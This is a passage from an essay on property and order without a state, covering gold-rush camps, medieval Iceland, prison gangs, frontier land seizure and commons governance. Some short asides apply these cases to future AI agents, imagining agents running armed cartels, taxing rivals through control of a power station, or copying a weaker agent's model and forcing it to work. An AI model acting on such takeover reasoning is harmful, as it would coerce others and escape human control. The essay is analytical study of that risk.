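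Whether such a price-fixing scheme could last depends on the same threshold as honesty in repeated trade. Suppose there are 100 customers, and an enforcer earns a profit of 1 per customer under competition and 5 under price-fixing. An enforcer that undercut the others could serve all 100 customers for one period at a profit of 4 each, after which competition would return for good.

| Number of enforcers | Profit each from price-fixing | Profit from undercutting once | Profit each under competition | Lowest discount factor for price-fixing |
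|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 400 | 50 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 50 | 400 | 10 | 0.90 |

Price-fixing is harder with more enforcers, but ten very patient enforcers could still manage it. AI agents patient enough to keep their agreements without a court might therefore also be patient enough to run a cartel. The example assumes that newcomers stay out and that customers have no other choice. If newcomers could enter easily, high prices would attract them, and the enforcers would have to let them in or stop them by force.

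Enforcers have weapons, so a cartel of them can attack a newcomer or a member that cuts its prices, which an ordinary cartel usually cannot do. Customers would be safer if they could defend themselves, or if no group of enforcers could overpower the rest. Enforcers would also have to be counted by who controls them, because ten run by copies of the same agent might act as one.

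## Historical orders among rough equals

People have sometimes held property and kept agreements without a state able to enforce them, in places where nobody was strong enough to take everything. Gold miners in California did so for a few years after 1848, and the free farmers of medieval Iceland for more than three centuries. Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean and inmates of modern prisons lived under states but had reasons to rely on their own rules. Researchers still disagree about why people in these groups followed the rules.

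### The California gold camps

James Marshall found gold at a Californian sawmill on 24 January 1848, nine days before Mexico ceded California to the United States in a peace treaty. In February the American military governor abolished Mexican mining law and put nothing in its place. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, shows that the miners were legally trespassers on federal land until 1866, and that in the early years nobody could evict them. A soldier earned $7 a month when a miner averaged about $20 a day, so troops sent to keep order deserted.

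Gold miners had few rules at first. One man struck gold while digging a hole for a tent pole and soon had some forty picks swinging around him. In other places, miners left a hole alone if its owner's tools were still in it. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) compares a miner's right to his hole with a customer's right to a chair in a crowded café, which lasts while he sits there and for a short time if he leaves his coat on it.

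By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and good ground was scarce. Miners began to hold meetings where a majority set the rules for a district a few miles across. At Jackass Gulch, for example, a claim could be up to 100 feet square. A miner lost his claim if he stayed away for five days when there was water to work with, unless he was ill or had another good excuse. A jury of five settled disputes. Neighbours would help a miner drive off intruders as long as he kept the rules, but if he broke them, anyone could "jump" (take over) his claim.

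The economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright collected 147 of these codes, about 30% of all that miners wrote, and published their analysis in 2005. The table, from Clay and Wright (2012) in *Gold Rush Legacy*, covers the 52 codes from 1850 to 1852.

| Provision | Number of codes (out of 52) |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a miner could hold by occupying them | 47 |
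| Duty to work the claim | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer it | 36 |
| Way of settling disputes | 24 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |

The economist John Umbeck argued in *Might Makes Rights* (1981), and in a book from the same year, that force lay behind these rules, because miners agreed on the division that fighting would have produced. Fighting for land takes time away from mining, so a miner would fight for more ground only as long as the extra gold was worth the lost work. If all the miners can foresee the resulting division, they can agree to it without fighting. According to the summary in Kimbrough's *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement* (2011), the theory predicts that miners who fight equally well will get claims of equal size where gold is spread evenly, and smaller claims where the ground is richer.

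The mining codes broadly fit this account. In 1856 the miners of Kelsey allowed claims of 9,000 square feet on ground that others had already worked, but only 5,000 in a newly discovered ravine. The earliest claims were 10 to 15 feet square. By 1857, when the rich surface gold was gone, some codes allowed claims 100 yards square. Umbeck also describes a river bar where newcomers without claims far outnumbered the owners. The newcomers called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, and the owners had to accept it. Among men who shoot equally well, the majority would also win a fight.

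But miners who only wanted everyone to have a fair chance would also have made claims small where the ground was rich and crowded. The miners themselves explained the rules this way, and Zerbe and Anderson (2001) take the explanation seriously in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, arguing that shared ideas about equality and reward for work served as focal points. They also object that Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims, though this alone does not refute Umbeck, who thought the miners agreed in order to avoid fighting.

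McDowell raises two stronger objections. Umbeck's calculation compares hours of fighting with hours of mining, but a man who risks being shot is not weighing hours, so the calculation fails when miners have guns. Two thirds of Umbeck's codes also date from after the rush. McDowell does not think American ideas of fairness explain the rules either, because Americans also thought property law in the eastern states was fair, and it let owners leave land idle. Miners in Brazil in the 1980s, who had no such tradition, held claims about five metres square and could lose them if they did not work them. McDowell found similar rights in Benin, and concludes that shallow gold and cheap tools produce this kind of property almost anywhere.

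Umbeck also thought the codes made claims secure, but Clay and Wright found that the codes dealt as much with the rights of jumpers as with those of holders. Jumping was the most common way to get a claim. The miners were racing to find a few very rich deposits, and most claims turned out to be poor, so a miner typically worked one just long enough to judge it and then moved on. He could expect to be a jumper as often as a holder. According to Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law*, the result was constant insecurity and litigation.

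Umbeck's best evidence that claims were secure is that some miners paid thousands of dollars for one, or dug ditches that would bring in nothing for months or years. When the federal government offered full title in 1866, almost nobody sought it, and gold production hardly changed. Both sides could be right if a claim was fairly safe while its holder worked it and open to anyone once he stopped. Among AI agents, a rule like this would let newcomers acquire idle hardware peacefully. They would then have less reason to attack, which was the danger Grafen saw in conventions that favour owners. But the rule would also push agents to keep chips running on pointless work, because they could not safely hold any in reserve.

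Claim holders did much of the enforcing themselves. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* tests Robert Sugden's account of conventions against eyewitness reports and finds that it fits. Miners left a claim alone because they expected its holder to defend it, and they accepted arbitrators' rulings without anyone enforcing them. Anthropologist David Cleary, whose work in Brazil McDowell draws on, suggests further reasons for leaving claims alone. A man who seized a claim there would have to face the victim's friends and relatives, and perhaps the police. Labourers would refuse to work for him, shops would refuse him credit, and neighbours would not lend him fuel.

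The miners' rough equality made all this possible, and that equality depended on technology. John Sutter, who owned the sawmill, had a large estate and tried to charge miners up to half of what they found. He soon lowered this to a third and gave up when a party from Oregon refused to pay. In Brazil, the discoverer of a site usually collects about 10% from the first arrivals but loses this income as the crowd grows. A few Brazilian landowners hired enough gunmen to keep independent miners out, and Cleary found their diggings the most violent of all. At Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea, miners protected their equality by making the few men who had brought motor pumps stop using them.

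In California the equality did not last. By 1851 or 1852 the easy gold was running out and mining needed expensive equipment, so men who had worked for themselves began to work for wages. Companies that diverted whole rivers had too much at stake to regulate themselves as individual miners did, and they often went to court. From 1851 a state law also directed judges to decide mining cases by the miners' own customs, which gave later claims some official backing. The camps therefore ran without a state for only about three years. Even then the order protected only some people. Americans expelled miners of other ethnic groups by force and treated Native Californians even worse.

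### The Maghribi traders

A merchant who shipped goods across the Mediterranean could not watch the agent who sold them, so the agent could underreport the price and keep the difference. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied how the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean, handled this problem in the eleventh century. He used merchants' letters from the geniza, a store of discarded papers in a Cairo synagogue. He concluded that the law could do little to enforce agreements between merchants and their agents, and that the traders relied on a coalition. Its members hired each other as agents, and if an agent cheated one member, all of them stopped hiring him.

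A merchant who has not been cheated needs some reason to join the boycott, and a model that Greif published in 1993 provides one that does not depend on loyalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can steal 30 and has a discount factor of 0.9. If only his victim refused to rehire him, and he could find a new employer after one idle period, the job would have to pay about 33 a period more than his next best option to keep him honest. If every member shunned him for good, about 3.3 more would be enough. The coalition therefore makes honest agents much cheaper to employ.

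Suppose that one job in ten ends each period through nobody's fault. An agent with a clean record finds another at once. A known cheat who had found work could not find another job if his ended, so he would have less to lose by stealing again, and a merchant would have to pay him an extra 7 a period to keep him honest. A merchant will prefer the agent with the clean record simply because he can pay that agent less.

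Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, thinks this analysis leaves out important parts of what the traders did. He offers two other models, one of which includes "formal friendships", long-term partnerships between two or more traders. The punishments in his models are closer to those the traders used, and he argues that they may have been necessary when information was poor.

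Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, first in a 2008 working paper and then in a 2012 article. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders had networks of trusted associates, which helped to keep people honest. They think this mixture of law and informal pressure made the Maghribis much like European merchants of the time.

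Greif answered the working paper in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He argued that courts played only a marginal part in long-distance trade, and that his critics repeatedly cited legal actions unrelated to it. His reply to the 2012 article, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), defends his contrast between the Maghribis and the merchants of Genoa. He says the Genoese relied more on the law and on reputation between individual merchants and agents, while the Maghribis relied on the judgement of the whole group.

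Counting the boycotts and lawsuits in the letters is unlikely to settle this, because a threat that kept agents honest would rarely have been carried out. A surviving lawsuit shows that a trader could go to court, but not that fear of the courts kept most agents honest. It would be more useful to know what happened to agents after someone accused them, especially whether merchants who had lost nothing stopped hiring them.

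Both sides agree that the Maghribi traders had courts and also used informal pressure, so they are not a clean example of contracts without a sovereign. Their coalition dealt with cheating but not armed robbery. Even against cheating, it fails when an agent could steal so much that keeping him honest would cost more than his services are worth.

### Medieval Iceland

Iceland's order had to deal with violence as well as cheating. Norse settlers arrived in the late ninth century, and in about 930 they set up a national assembly with a legislature and courts. They had no king, army or police. About forty chieftains, called godar, led the legislature and chose the judges. A chieftaincy was private property, which its holder could sell or leave to an heir. But it was worth little without followers, and a free farmer could choose which chieftain to support. Brewminate, a history website, credits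 this choice with keeping Iceland's leaders tightly constrained for much of the country's history.

In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), David Friedman describes how people enforced the law without officials. There were no public prosecutors, so the victim or the victim's family had to bring the case. A man who killed openly owed the family a fine, but one who killed in secret was a murderer and could be outlawed even if he was willing to pay. Outlawry was also the penalty for ignoring a judgment. Anyone could kill an outlaw, and anyone who sheltered him risked a lawsuit. If the outlaw fought back, everyone he injured on the other side had a new claim against him.

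A poor farmer might still be unable to take on a powerful neighbour, so Icelandic law let him transfer his claim to someone stronger. Suppose the neighbour takes goods worth 20 from the farmer, and the fine is 30. The farmer has a 20% chance of collecting it, and trying would cost him 10, so he would lose 4 on average. A chieftain with a 90% chance of collecting, at a cost of 5, would gain 22 on average, so he can pay the farmer for the claim and still profit. The neighbour now expects to pay 27 for taking goods worth 20, so he leaves them alone.

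This is one of the few historical devices that let the weak benefit from inequality of power. It depends on having several strong buyers. If two chieftains compete for the claim, the farmer may get most of the 22, but a single chieftain could offer him almost nothing. If the thief were the only chieftain, nobody would buy the claim.

By the early thirteenth century Iceland was moving in that direction. A handful of families had acquired nearly all the chieftaincies, and from about 1220 they fought each other for control of the island. A farmer who disliked his chieftain might have to travel a long way to find another, and the two chieftains might be at war. The leading chieftains also sought backing from the king of Norway, and several of them became his retainers. Between 1262 and 1264, after more than 330 years under the old order, the Icelanders accepted the king as their ruler and agreed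 to pay him tax.

Scholars give different reasons for the concentration. Chieftaincies were for sale, so a rich family could buy its rivals' positions without breaking any rule. Some writers put more weight on the church tithe, introduced in the 1090s, because chieftains who owned churches kept part of it and no longer depended on pleasing their followers for that income. Either way, unequal wealth came first and later led to unequal fighting power, much as in the model of enforcers whose fees make the largest one stronger. No Icelandic family won outright, however, and the sovereign came from abroad.

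The severity of the collapse is also debatable. Friedman calculated that even during the civil war, Icelanders killed each other at about the US murder rate at the time he was writing, though Icelanders found the violence intolerable. Friedman treats the earlier centuries as a nearly pure example of private law, and modern anarchists have embraced the example. Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, agrees that Icelanders privately made, judged and enforced their law but criticises the anarchist picture of the society.

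The sources do little to settle such disagreements. The surviving law books list rules and penalties but do not record how often a poor man collected what a court had awarded him. The sagas describe feuds and settlements in detail, but most of their authors lived in the thirteenth century or later and wrote about people who had died two or three hundred years earlier. An author who had lived through civil war could easily have portrayed the earlier period as more orderly than it was, or attributed to it the kind of violence he knew.

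### Prison gangs

Prisons are better documented, and there are many of them, so researchers can compare one order with another. Inmates who trade in drugs and other contraband cannot go to court over an unpaid debt, and guards protect them only some of the time. In the 1940s and 1950s, Californian inmates managed without gangs. They followed a "convict code", according to the Cato Institute's *The Social Order of the Underworld*, a review of political economist David Skarbek's book. Prisoners were few, had similar backgrounds and often came from the same towns, so an inmate who cheated or informed on others soon had a bad reputation with everyone.

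Reputations of this kind are hard to maintain in a large prison. Among 200 inmates there are 19,900 pairs who might deal with each other, but among 4,000 there are almost 8 million. Skarbek argues that gangs solved the problem by taking responsibility for their members. A lender no longer has to know the borrower, only which gang he belongs to, because the gang will either pay the debt or force him to pay. If the 4,000 inmates belong to ten gangs, there are only 45 pairs of gangs.

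Relying on gangs instead of the convict code resembles giving names to data centres instead of to the agents that run there. It also shifts power from individual inmates to gangs. Under the code, any inmate could shun a cheat, whereas a gang can beat its own members and decide which debts to honour. An inmate without a gang has nobody to vouch for him, however honest he is.

California's prison population became more diverse as well as larger, so Skarbek (2016), in *Covenants without the Sword*, compares prisons around the world. He finds that inmates create their own institutions where official ones fall short, and that the size and make-up of the population explain whether inmates rely on ostracism or on something more centralised. Smaller American prison systems fit the pattern. The speaker in Asterisk's interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs* describes South Carolina, where inmates live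 under many of the same conditions as in California but are far fewer. No gangs dominate there as they do in California, and the social order resembles the old convict code.

Prison gangs can also govern people outside prison. The Mexican Mafia, a California prison gang, taxes Hispanic street gangs that sell drugs. The dealers pay because they expect to be in jail one day, where the Mexican Mafia could hurt them. In return, it enforces their deals, protects their property and settles their disputes, since it collects more when the trade runs smoothly.

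*Counterproductive Punishment* (Lessing 2017) models prison gangs' power over dealers outside and shows that it grows when arrest becomes more likely or sentences get longer. Suppose a gang could do 100 worth of harm to a jailed dealer who had refused to pay. A dealer with a 10% chance of going to jail would pay up to 10 to avoid that risk, and one with a 50% chance would pay up to 50. In leading cases across the Americas, Lessing found that sharp rises in imprisonment came before big increases in gangs' power on the street. An AI agent that controlled something the others had to use, such as the only power station in reach, could tax and govern them in the same way, even if it were no stronger than they were elsewhere.

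Prison gangs still operate under a state. It feeds the inmates, keeps most weapons away from them and can move a gang leader to another prison, so gangs never have to defend the things that keep their members alive. Inmates also cannot leave, whereas free agents might leave a harsh gang.

### Orders that left no records

Researchers can study only the orders that left traces, and orders that failed early probably left fewer. Suppose miners founded 100 camps, of which 50 became orderly and 50 soon broke up in violence. If 60% of the orderly camps left a written code but only 10% of the violent ones did, historians would find 35 codes. Thirty of these, or 86%, would come from orderly camps, although only half the camps were orderly.

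Few of California's original mining agreements from 1849 survive, because miners never wrote many of them down and fires destroyed most of the rest. About 70% of the codes are missing from Clay and Wright's collection of 147. McDowell adds that scholars have studied very few of the hundreds of gold rushes of the past century, and that the anthropologists who did were not focusing on property. She thinks the rules might be very different in remote regions controlled by armed gangs, but research there is dangerous.

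Records can also mislead in the other direction, because a dispute that reaches a judge is written down, while a deal that both sides keep may leave no record. Court files therefore make an order look more quarrelsome, and more dependent on courts, than it was. This bias may affect Clay and Wright's evidence of litigation and the lawsuits in the dispute over the Maghribis.

These cases are also a biased sample, because economists who want to know whether people can manage without a state are drawn to places where people seem to have managed. Iceland would be much less famous if its order had collapsed after ten years. Such cases are good evidence that an order without a sovereign can exist among rough equals, but poor evidence of how often one would form or how long it would usually last.

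In California in the 1850s and 1860s, settlers and landowners fought what became known as the squatter wars over land whose ownership was extremely uncertain. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, points out that the two sides rarely signed contracts to limit the damage, even though courts would have enforced them.

A better comparison selects places by something other than whether order survived. Research described by AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, does this for the American West by comparing mineral deposits discovered before government arrived with those discovered afterwards. Violence was much more frequent where miners had come first, because force was the only way to claim a mine. The Californian camps may therefore have been more peaceful than most, or they may have been peaceful partly because the gold was found early, when a miner who met resistance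 could still move upstream and dig there.

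## Historical dealings between the strong and the weak

The Californian miners who respected one another's claims were digging on land that Native Californians had lived on for generations. The miners drove those people out, forced them to work or killed them. Stronger groups have sometimes paid for what they wanted instead. The United States at first bought much of the land it wanted from Native nations, and armed traders in nineteenth-century Africa often paid for ivory even when they were strong enough to rob the sellers.

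### Raid or trade on the American frontier

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why white settlers and Native Americans fought increasingly often, even though both sides would normally lose less by negotiating. In their model, each side decides whether to press its claim to a piece of land or give it up. If both press their claims, they either agree on a price (trade) or fight for the land (raid). The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that the choice depends on how hard each option is. Better weapons make raiding easier, and clear land rights make trading easier because the buyer knows whom to pay.

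Suppose, with invented numbers, that land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe living on it, and that negotiating costs the settlers 15. If the settlers have a 90% chance of winning a war that would cost them 20, they expect to gain 70 by fighting. They would therefore spend up to 30 to get the land peacefully, or 15 after negotiating costs. The tribe expects at most 6 from a war, so both sides would do better with a sale at any price between 6 and 15.

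Now suppose an army does the fighting, and the settlers bear only 2 of the cost while taxpayers bear the other 18. The settlers would spend no more than 12 on a purchase, which is less than the negotiations alone would cost, so they raid, even though the war is no cheaper than before.

| Settlers' chance of winning | War's cost to the settlers | Their expected gain from war | Most they would offer the tribe |
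|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 55 |
| 90% | 20 | 70 | 15 |
| 90% | 2 | 88 | Nothing |

Counts of treaties and battles between the United States and Native nations show a shift from negotiating to fighting. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and their number rose sharply after the army expanded in the Civil War. In 1871 Congress voted to stop ratifying treaties with Native nations.

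Anderson and McChesney attributed much of this change to the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted to take land by force usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, whose members had farms and trades to return to. A standing army could fight for them at the whole country's expense. It also created officers and officials who gained from war. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, quotes Anderson's later argument that fighting advanced their careers and budgets. In 1866 General William Sherman complained that he could not see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

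According to the Mises Institute's *The Standing Army*, Anderson and McChesney estimated that the army's creation added almost 12 battles a year, and its growth before and during the Civil War about 25, after allowing for population change and newly settled land. But in the same decades, settlers also reached the Plains, where nations that followed the bison had less clearly defined land rights, and soldiers acquired better guns. The mostly peaceful period may also have ended before the army grew, since the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates its end to about 1830.

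Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, found that the size of the army had no significant effect on the chance of conflict between 1869 and 1890. Immigration driven by European recessions, combined with access to railways, raised that chance by about 46%. The United States had a standing army throughout those years, so the result does not refute Anderson and McChesney, but it does suggest that the number of people who wanted the land mattered too. Railways also made war cheaper, since new settlements along them could supply the troops. Del Angel and colleagues add that settlers may sometimes have provoked an attack to bring in soldiers and army contracts.

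### What a treaty was worth

The threat of force could lower the price of land even in a peaceful purchase. In the invented example, the tribe might sell land it values at 60 for less than 15 because it expects to lose a war. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested this idea on treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the price of Native land.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that a choice between raiding and trading leaves out most of what happened. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, from settlement that drives off game to open attack. The Indigenous group then decides how strongly to resist, the settlers make an offer, and a refusal leads to war. Settlers use violence even when they intend to buy, because it lowers the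 price. A count of treaties therefore overstates how far the weaker side consented. Outsiders can reduce the violence and raise the payment by making it easier for the Indigenous group to resist.

American law also stopped individual settlers and European powers from making rival offers for Native land, so the government was the only serious buyer for a Native nation that wanted to sell.

The sellers also could not make the government pay. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a strongly anti-government account, describes how the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, or about six cents an acre. The government reneged on the payment. Thousands of settlers moved in, the crops failed in 1862, and the hungry Sioux fought a short war to take the land back and lost. Like the party in Hobbes who performs first, they had no way to make the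 other side keep its part of the agreement.

Native nations sometimes won, but victory gave them only temporary security. In 1868, after they beat the army in a war over the Bozeman Trail, a settlers' route through Wyoming and Montana, the government signed a treaty giving them complete control of their reservations. Del Angel and colleagues explain that the army could accept this partly because new railways had made the trail unnecessary. In the 1870s prospectors entered the Black Hills, in Sioux territory, looking for gold, and the government sent troops when the Sioux resisted. The Sioux had kept the hills only while nobody stronger had a use for them, like the weakest agent in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle.

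### Villages that sold to stronger traders

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) uses reports by about 20 European travellers to study villages in the interior of west-central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Middlemen came inland in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns, chose which villages to visit and could escape with whatever they took to the coast, where the villagers could not easily follow. A boycott would not have deterred them, because a caravan that the villagers refused to trade with could come back and rob them.

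One defence was to have little worth stealing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a caravan earns 10 if it stays at home. It can earn 20 by trading with a village that has full stores, or 30 by plundering it, so it plunders. If the villagers keep only what they need to live on, plunder brings the caravan 5 after travel costs, so it stays away, but the villagers have nothing to sell.

Credit let villagers trade with caravans without keeping stores of goods that the caravans could seize. A caravan supplied cloth, tobacco or alcohol in advance, and the villagers later gathered ivory or rubber as payment. Until then, the goods the caravan wanted were still in the forest, where it could not seize them, and the villagers soon used up what it had given them. If the later payment is worth 20, a caravan with a discount factor above 0.5 does better by lending than by staying at home.

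Villagers who owed goods to a caravan had to deliver them, because the caravan could still rob them if they didn't. The caravan's superior strength made the villagers' promise believable. One trader seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay him. Debt also gave the caravan a reason to protect the villagers from other caravans, since dead or ruined debtors could not pay.

In this trade, unlike in the earlier example of permanent seizure, a patient caravan has more reason to keep the peace than an impatient one, even if neither has a reputation to protect. A caravan that destroyed a village would not get the ivory that the villagers had yet to collect.

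Villages that held their wealth in livestock or slaves were less safe. If plunder there is worth 16, only a caravan with a discount factor above 0.8 will prefer to trade on credit, and less patient ones will attack. Leeson argues that such villages demanded tribute from traders to make up for what they lost in attacks. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the credit deal at 18, which is 2 more than plunder, so it will pay up to 2 for permission to trade. Villagers usually took the tribute in food, drink or novelties that a later caravan would not bother to steal.

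The reports fit this explanation fairly well. They rarely mention caravans lending to villages in the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade, but often mention it in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying almost $4 million of legitimate exports a year through Angola alone. But credit may have spread partly because hunting elephants takes months, and a hunter may want payment before he starts even if he doesn't fear robbery.

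Competition between caravans helped the villagers too. Leeson notes that a caravan with a local monopoly could have left them barely better off than they would have been without trade. But one traveller complained that people who dealt regularly with the coast had so much cloth that they charged more than his party could afford. Leeson found no evidence that the middlemen worked together to keep guns out of the villages.

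Even so, the villagers had to keep smaller stores than they would have liked to stay safe. The arrangement did not protect enslaved people, because a raider could carry them off at once and sell them.

### Native Californians during the gold rush

Dealings in California also began with some trade. The Oakland Museum of California cites a government report from 1848 estimating that half the gold diggers were Native people. Some worked for themselves. According to an 1850 account in Social History for Every Classroom, they at first exchanged handfuls of gold for food or old clothes but soon became more careful about the price.

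But white miners could dig the gold themselves, so they did not need these trading partners. They ruined the salmon streams and drove off game, while settlers' cattle and pigs ate the grasses and acorns that Native people lived on. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide*, a review of the historian Benjamin Madley's book *An American Genocide* (2016), describes how hungry Native people then killed livestock and settlers retaliated with far greater violence.

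In Karlin's interview *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, Madley estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873, and probably many more. Native Californians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Native people in the same period. The twentieth-century anthropologist Sherburne Cook had estimated about 4,300 violent Native deaths. Madley argues that the killings, together with the seizure of children and other acts, meet the United Nations definition of genocide.

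Madley calls California's elected officials "the primary architects of annihilation", whereas earlier historians had often blamed young men beyond the reach of the law and credited federal officials with trying to protect Native people. State officials barred Native people from testifying against whites, so whites who killed them had little to fear from the courts. In January 1851, Governor Peter Burnett predicted that "a war of extermination will continue to be waged" until Native people were extinct (quoted in Johnston-Dodds, *California and the Indian Wars*, 2002).

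The state and federal governments in California were too weak to evict miners from federal land, but they could still pay men to attack Native villages. California's governors called out or authorised at least 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, and legislators raised up to $1.51 million to pay for them. By 1863 the federal government had given the state more than $1 million towards these campaigns.

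The militia's part in the killing weakens the argument that a standing army made the difference. On that argument, militiamen would be reluctant to fight because they bore the cost themselves, but in California men enlisted for the pay. Who paid for the fighting seems to have mattered more than whether the soldiers served full time.

Government money does not explain all the killing. Madley estimates that soldiers killed at least 1,688 people and the militia expeditions at least 1,342. Vigilantes were responsible for most of the other deaths, which made up about two thirds of the total. He argues that the expeditions encouraged vigilantes by showing that the state would reward killers rather than punish them. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because vigilantes may have faced so little danger that many would have attacked anyway.

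The federal government gave Native Californians little protection. In 1851 and 1852 officials negotiated 18 treaties that would have set aside land for them, but the Senate rejected the treaties because Californians wanted nothing valuable reserved for Native people. The government did set up reservations, but it did not supply enough food or keep attackers out.

Settlers wanted Native labour, but they could get it by force. A state law allowed officials to arrest Native people as vagrants and auction off those they convicted. Settlers could also take children and keep them as workers, girls until 15 and boys until 18. At Clear Lake, the ranchers Charles Stone and Andrew Kelsey confiscated their Native workers' weapons, underfed them and punished them viciously. The workers killed both men in 1849. Soldiers and vigilantes then attacked Native people across the region, whether or not they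 had taken part in the killings, and killed between 200 and 400 at one place alone.

Workers who rebelled against a rancher at Clear Lake also had to face the army, so the settlers did not have to subdue them alone. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people join in punishing a thief, which can protect the weak, but at Clear Lake this kind of joint force protected the ranchers from their victims. Miners could defend their claims without help from Native Californians, so their rules could leave Native Californians out.

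### Why the strong traded in some places and seized in others

| Case | Could the strong get what they wanted without the weak side's cooperation? | Who paid for the force? | Did the strong act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American frontier before the 1840s | Yes, by winning a war for the land | Mostly settlers and local militias | The government restricted rival buyers |
| American frontier after the Civil War | Yes, at less risk | Taxpayers | Yes |
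| Ivory and rubber in west-central Africa | No | Each caravan | Usually not |
| Gold-rush California | Yes, including forced labour | Miners, then state and federal taxpayers | Yes, against Native people |

The African trade gives the best evidence on whether the villagers' cooperation mattered, because similar caravans dealt with similar villages for different goods. Caravans could seize slaves and livestock at once, but they could seize ivory and rubber only after someone had gathered them. The evidence on whether it mattered who paid for force is weaker, because the American army grew while weapons, railways and settlement were also changing. Acting together could help the strong win fights, but it could also let them pay less when they chose to buy.

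For the AI agents A and B, chips are more like land or gold than ivory, because A could run them without B's help. B might be safer if it rented its hardware, sold work that only it could do, and took payment in advance. Even then, A might copy B's trained model and force the copy to work, much as slave raiders took people when they could not take ivory. And if A could do the work just as well itself, it would have no reason to buy from B.

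### Limits of the comparison

These gaps in power between groups of humans came from weapons, numbers and organisation more than from ability. Native Americans could learn to use rifles, and the Sioux destroyed George Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in 1876. A much less capable AI agent might be unable to understand its rival's weapons, let alone copy them. Settlers and traders also had some reason to keep the weaker side alive because they needed other people's labour, whereas a sufficiently capable AI agent might not need the labour of weaker agents.

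Other differences make the Californian case look worse than a conflict over resources alone would. The Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000, but the killings Madley counted account for only about 8% to 13% of that fall. Disease, starvation and exposure also killed many people and kept the population from recovering. Racism, fear and revenge led settlers to kill people whose labour they could have used. AI agents might not have these motives, or they might have other aims that made them just as destructive.

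The settlers shared a moral tradition that condemned murder, and some Americans protested against the killings at the time. The protests did not stop the killings, which continued for about 25 years.

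## Field studies of shared resources governed by their users

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users, and each user's consumption leaves less for the rest. Farmers on the same canal all draw on one supply, so they cannot separate as easily as gold miners, who could divide a river bar into claims and leave one another alone. For AI agents, the shared resource might be a power grid or a river that cools several data centres.

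Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten herders share a meadow. One more cow would bring its owner 10, but it would eat grass that the whole herd needs, so each herder would lose 1.5. The owner still gains 8.5 overall, so every herder adds a cow, and each then gains 10 but loses 15. A limit on the herd would help them all if someone enforced it. But a herder who catches a cheat does all the work, while all ten share the benefit.

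Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that users could not solve the problems of sharing a resource, and recommended government control or private ownership. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, describe this as the belief that users are stuck in a Hobbesian state of nature. They reply that users often make and enforce their own rules, and that these rules work.

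### Ostrom's method

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) set out the evidence in *Governing the Commons*, drawing mostly on detailed case studies by other researchers. For each case she asked how predictable the resource was, how much its users depended on it, how alike they were, and which rules they followed in practice. Then she worked out how those rules changed what each user stood to gain or lose.

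Her long-lived cases were mountain meadows and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. She chose them because they had lasted, so they do not show how often such arrangements survive. But she compared them with failures, in which users fought, ruined the resource or wasted what they could have gained from it.

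### Water in Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of which were already old customs. When Ostrom wrote, the Turia River fed eight main canals there, and the farmers on seven of them governed themselves. More than 80% of the farms covered less than a hectare.

Water rights belong to the land, in proportion to its area. When water is low, as it usually is, farmers along a channel take turns in a fixed order. A farmer may take all he needs as long as he wastes none, but if he isn't ready to open his gate when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most danger get water first.

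The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must farm land there and who appoints guards to patrol the canal. Every Thursday the syndics hold court outside Valencia's cathedral, without lawyers and in front of many onlookers. The syndic of the canal in dispute does not take part, and the others decide the case immediately.

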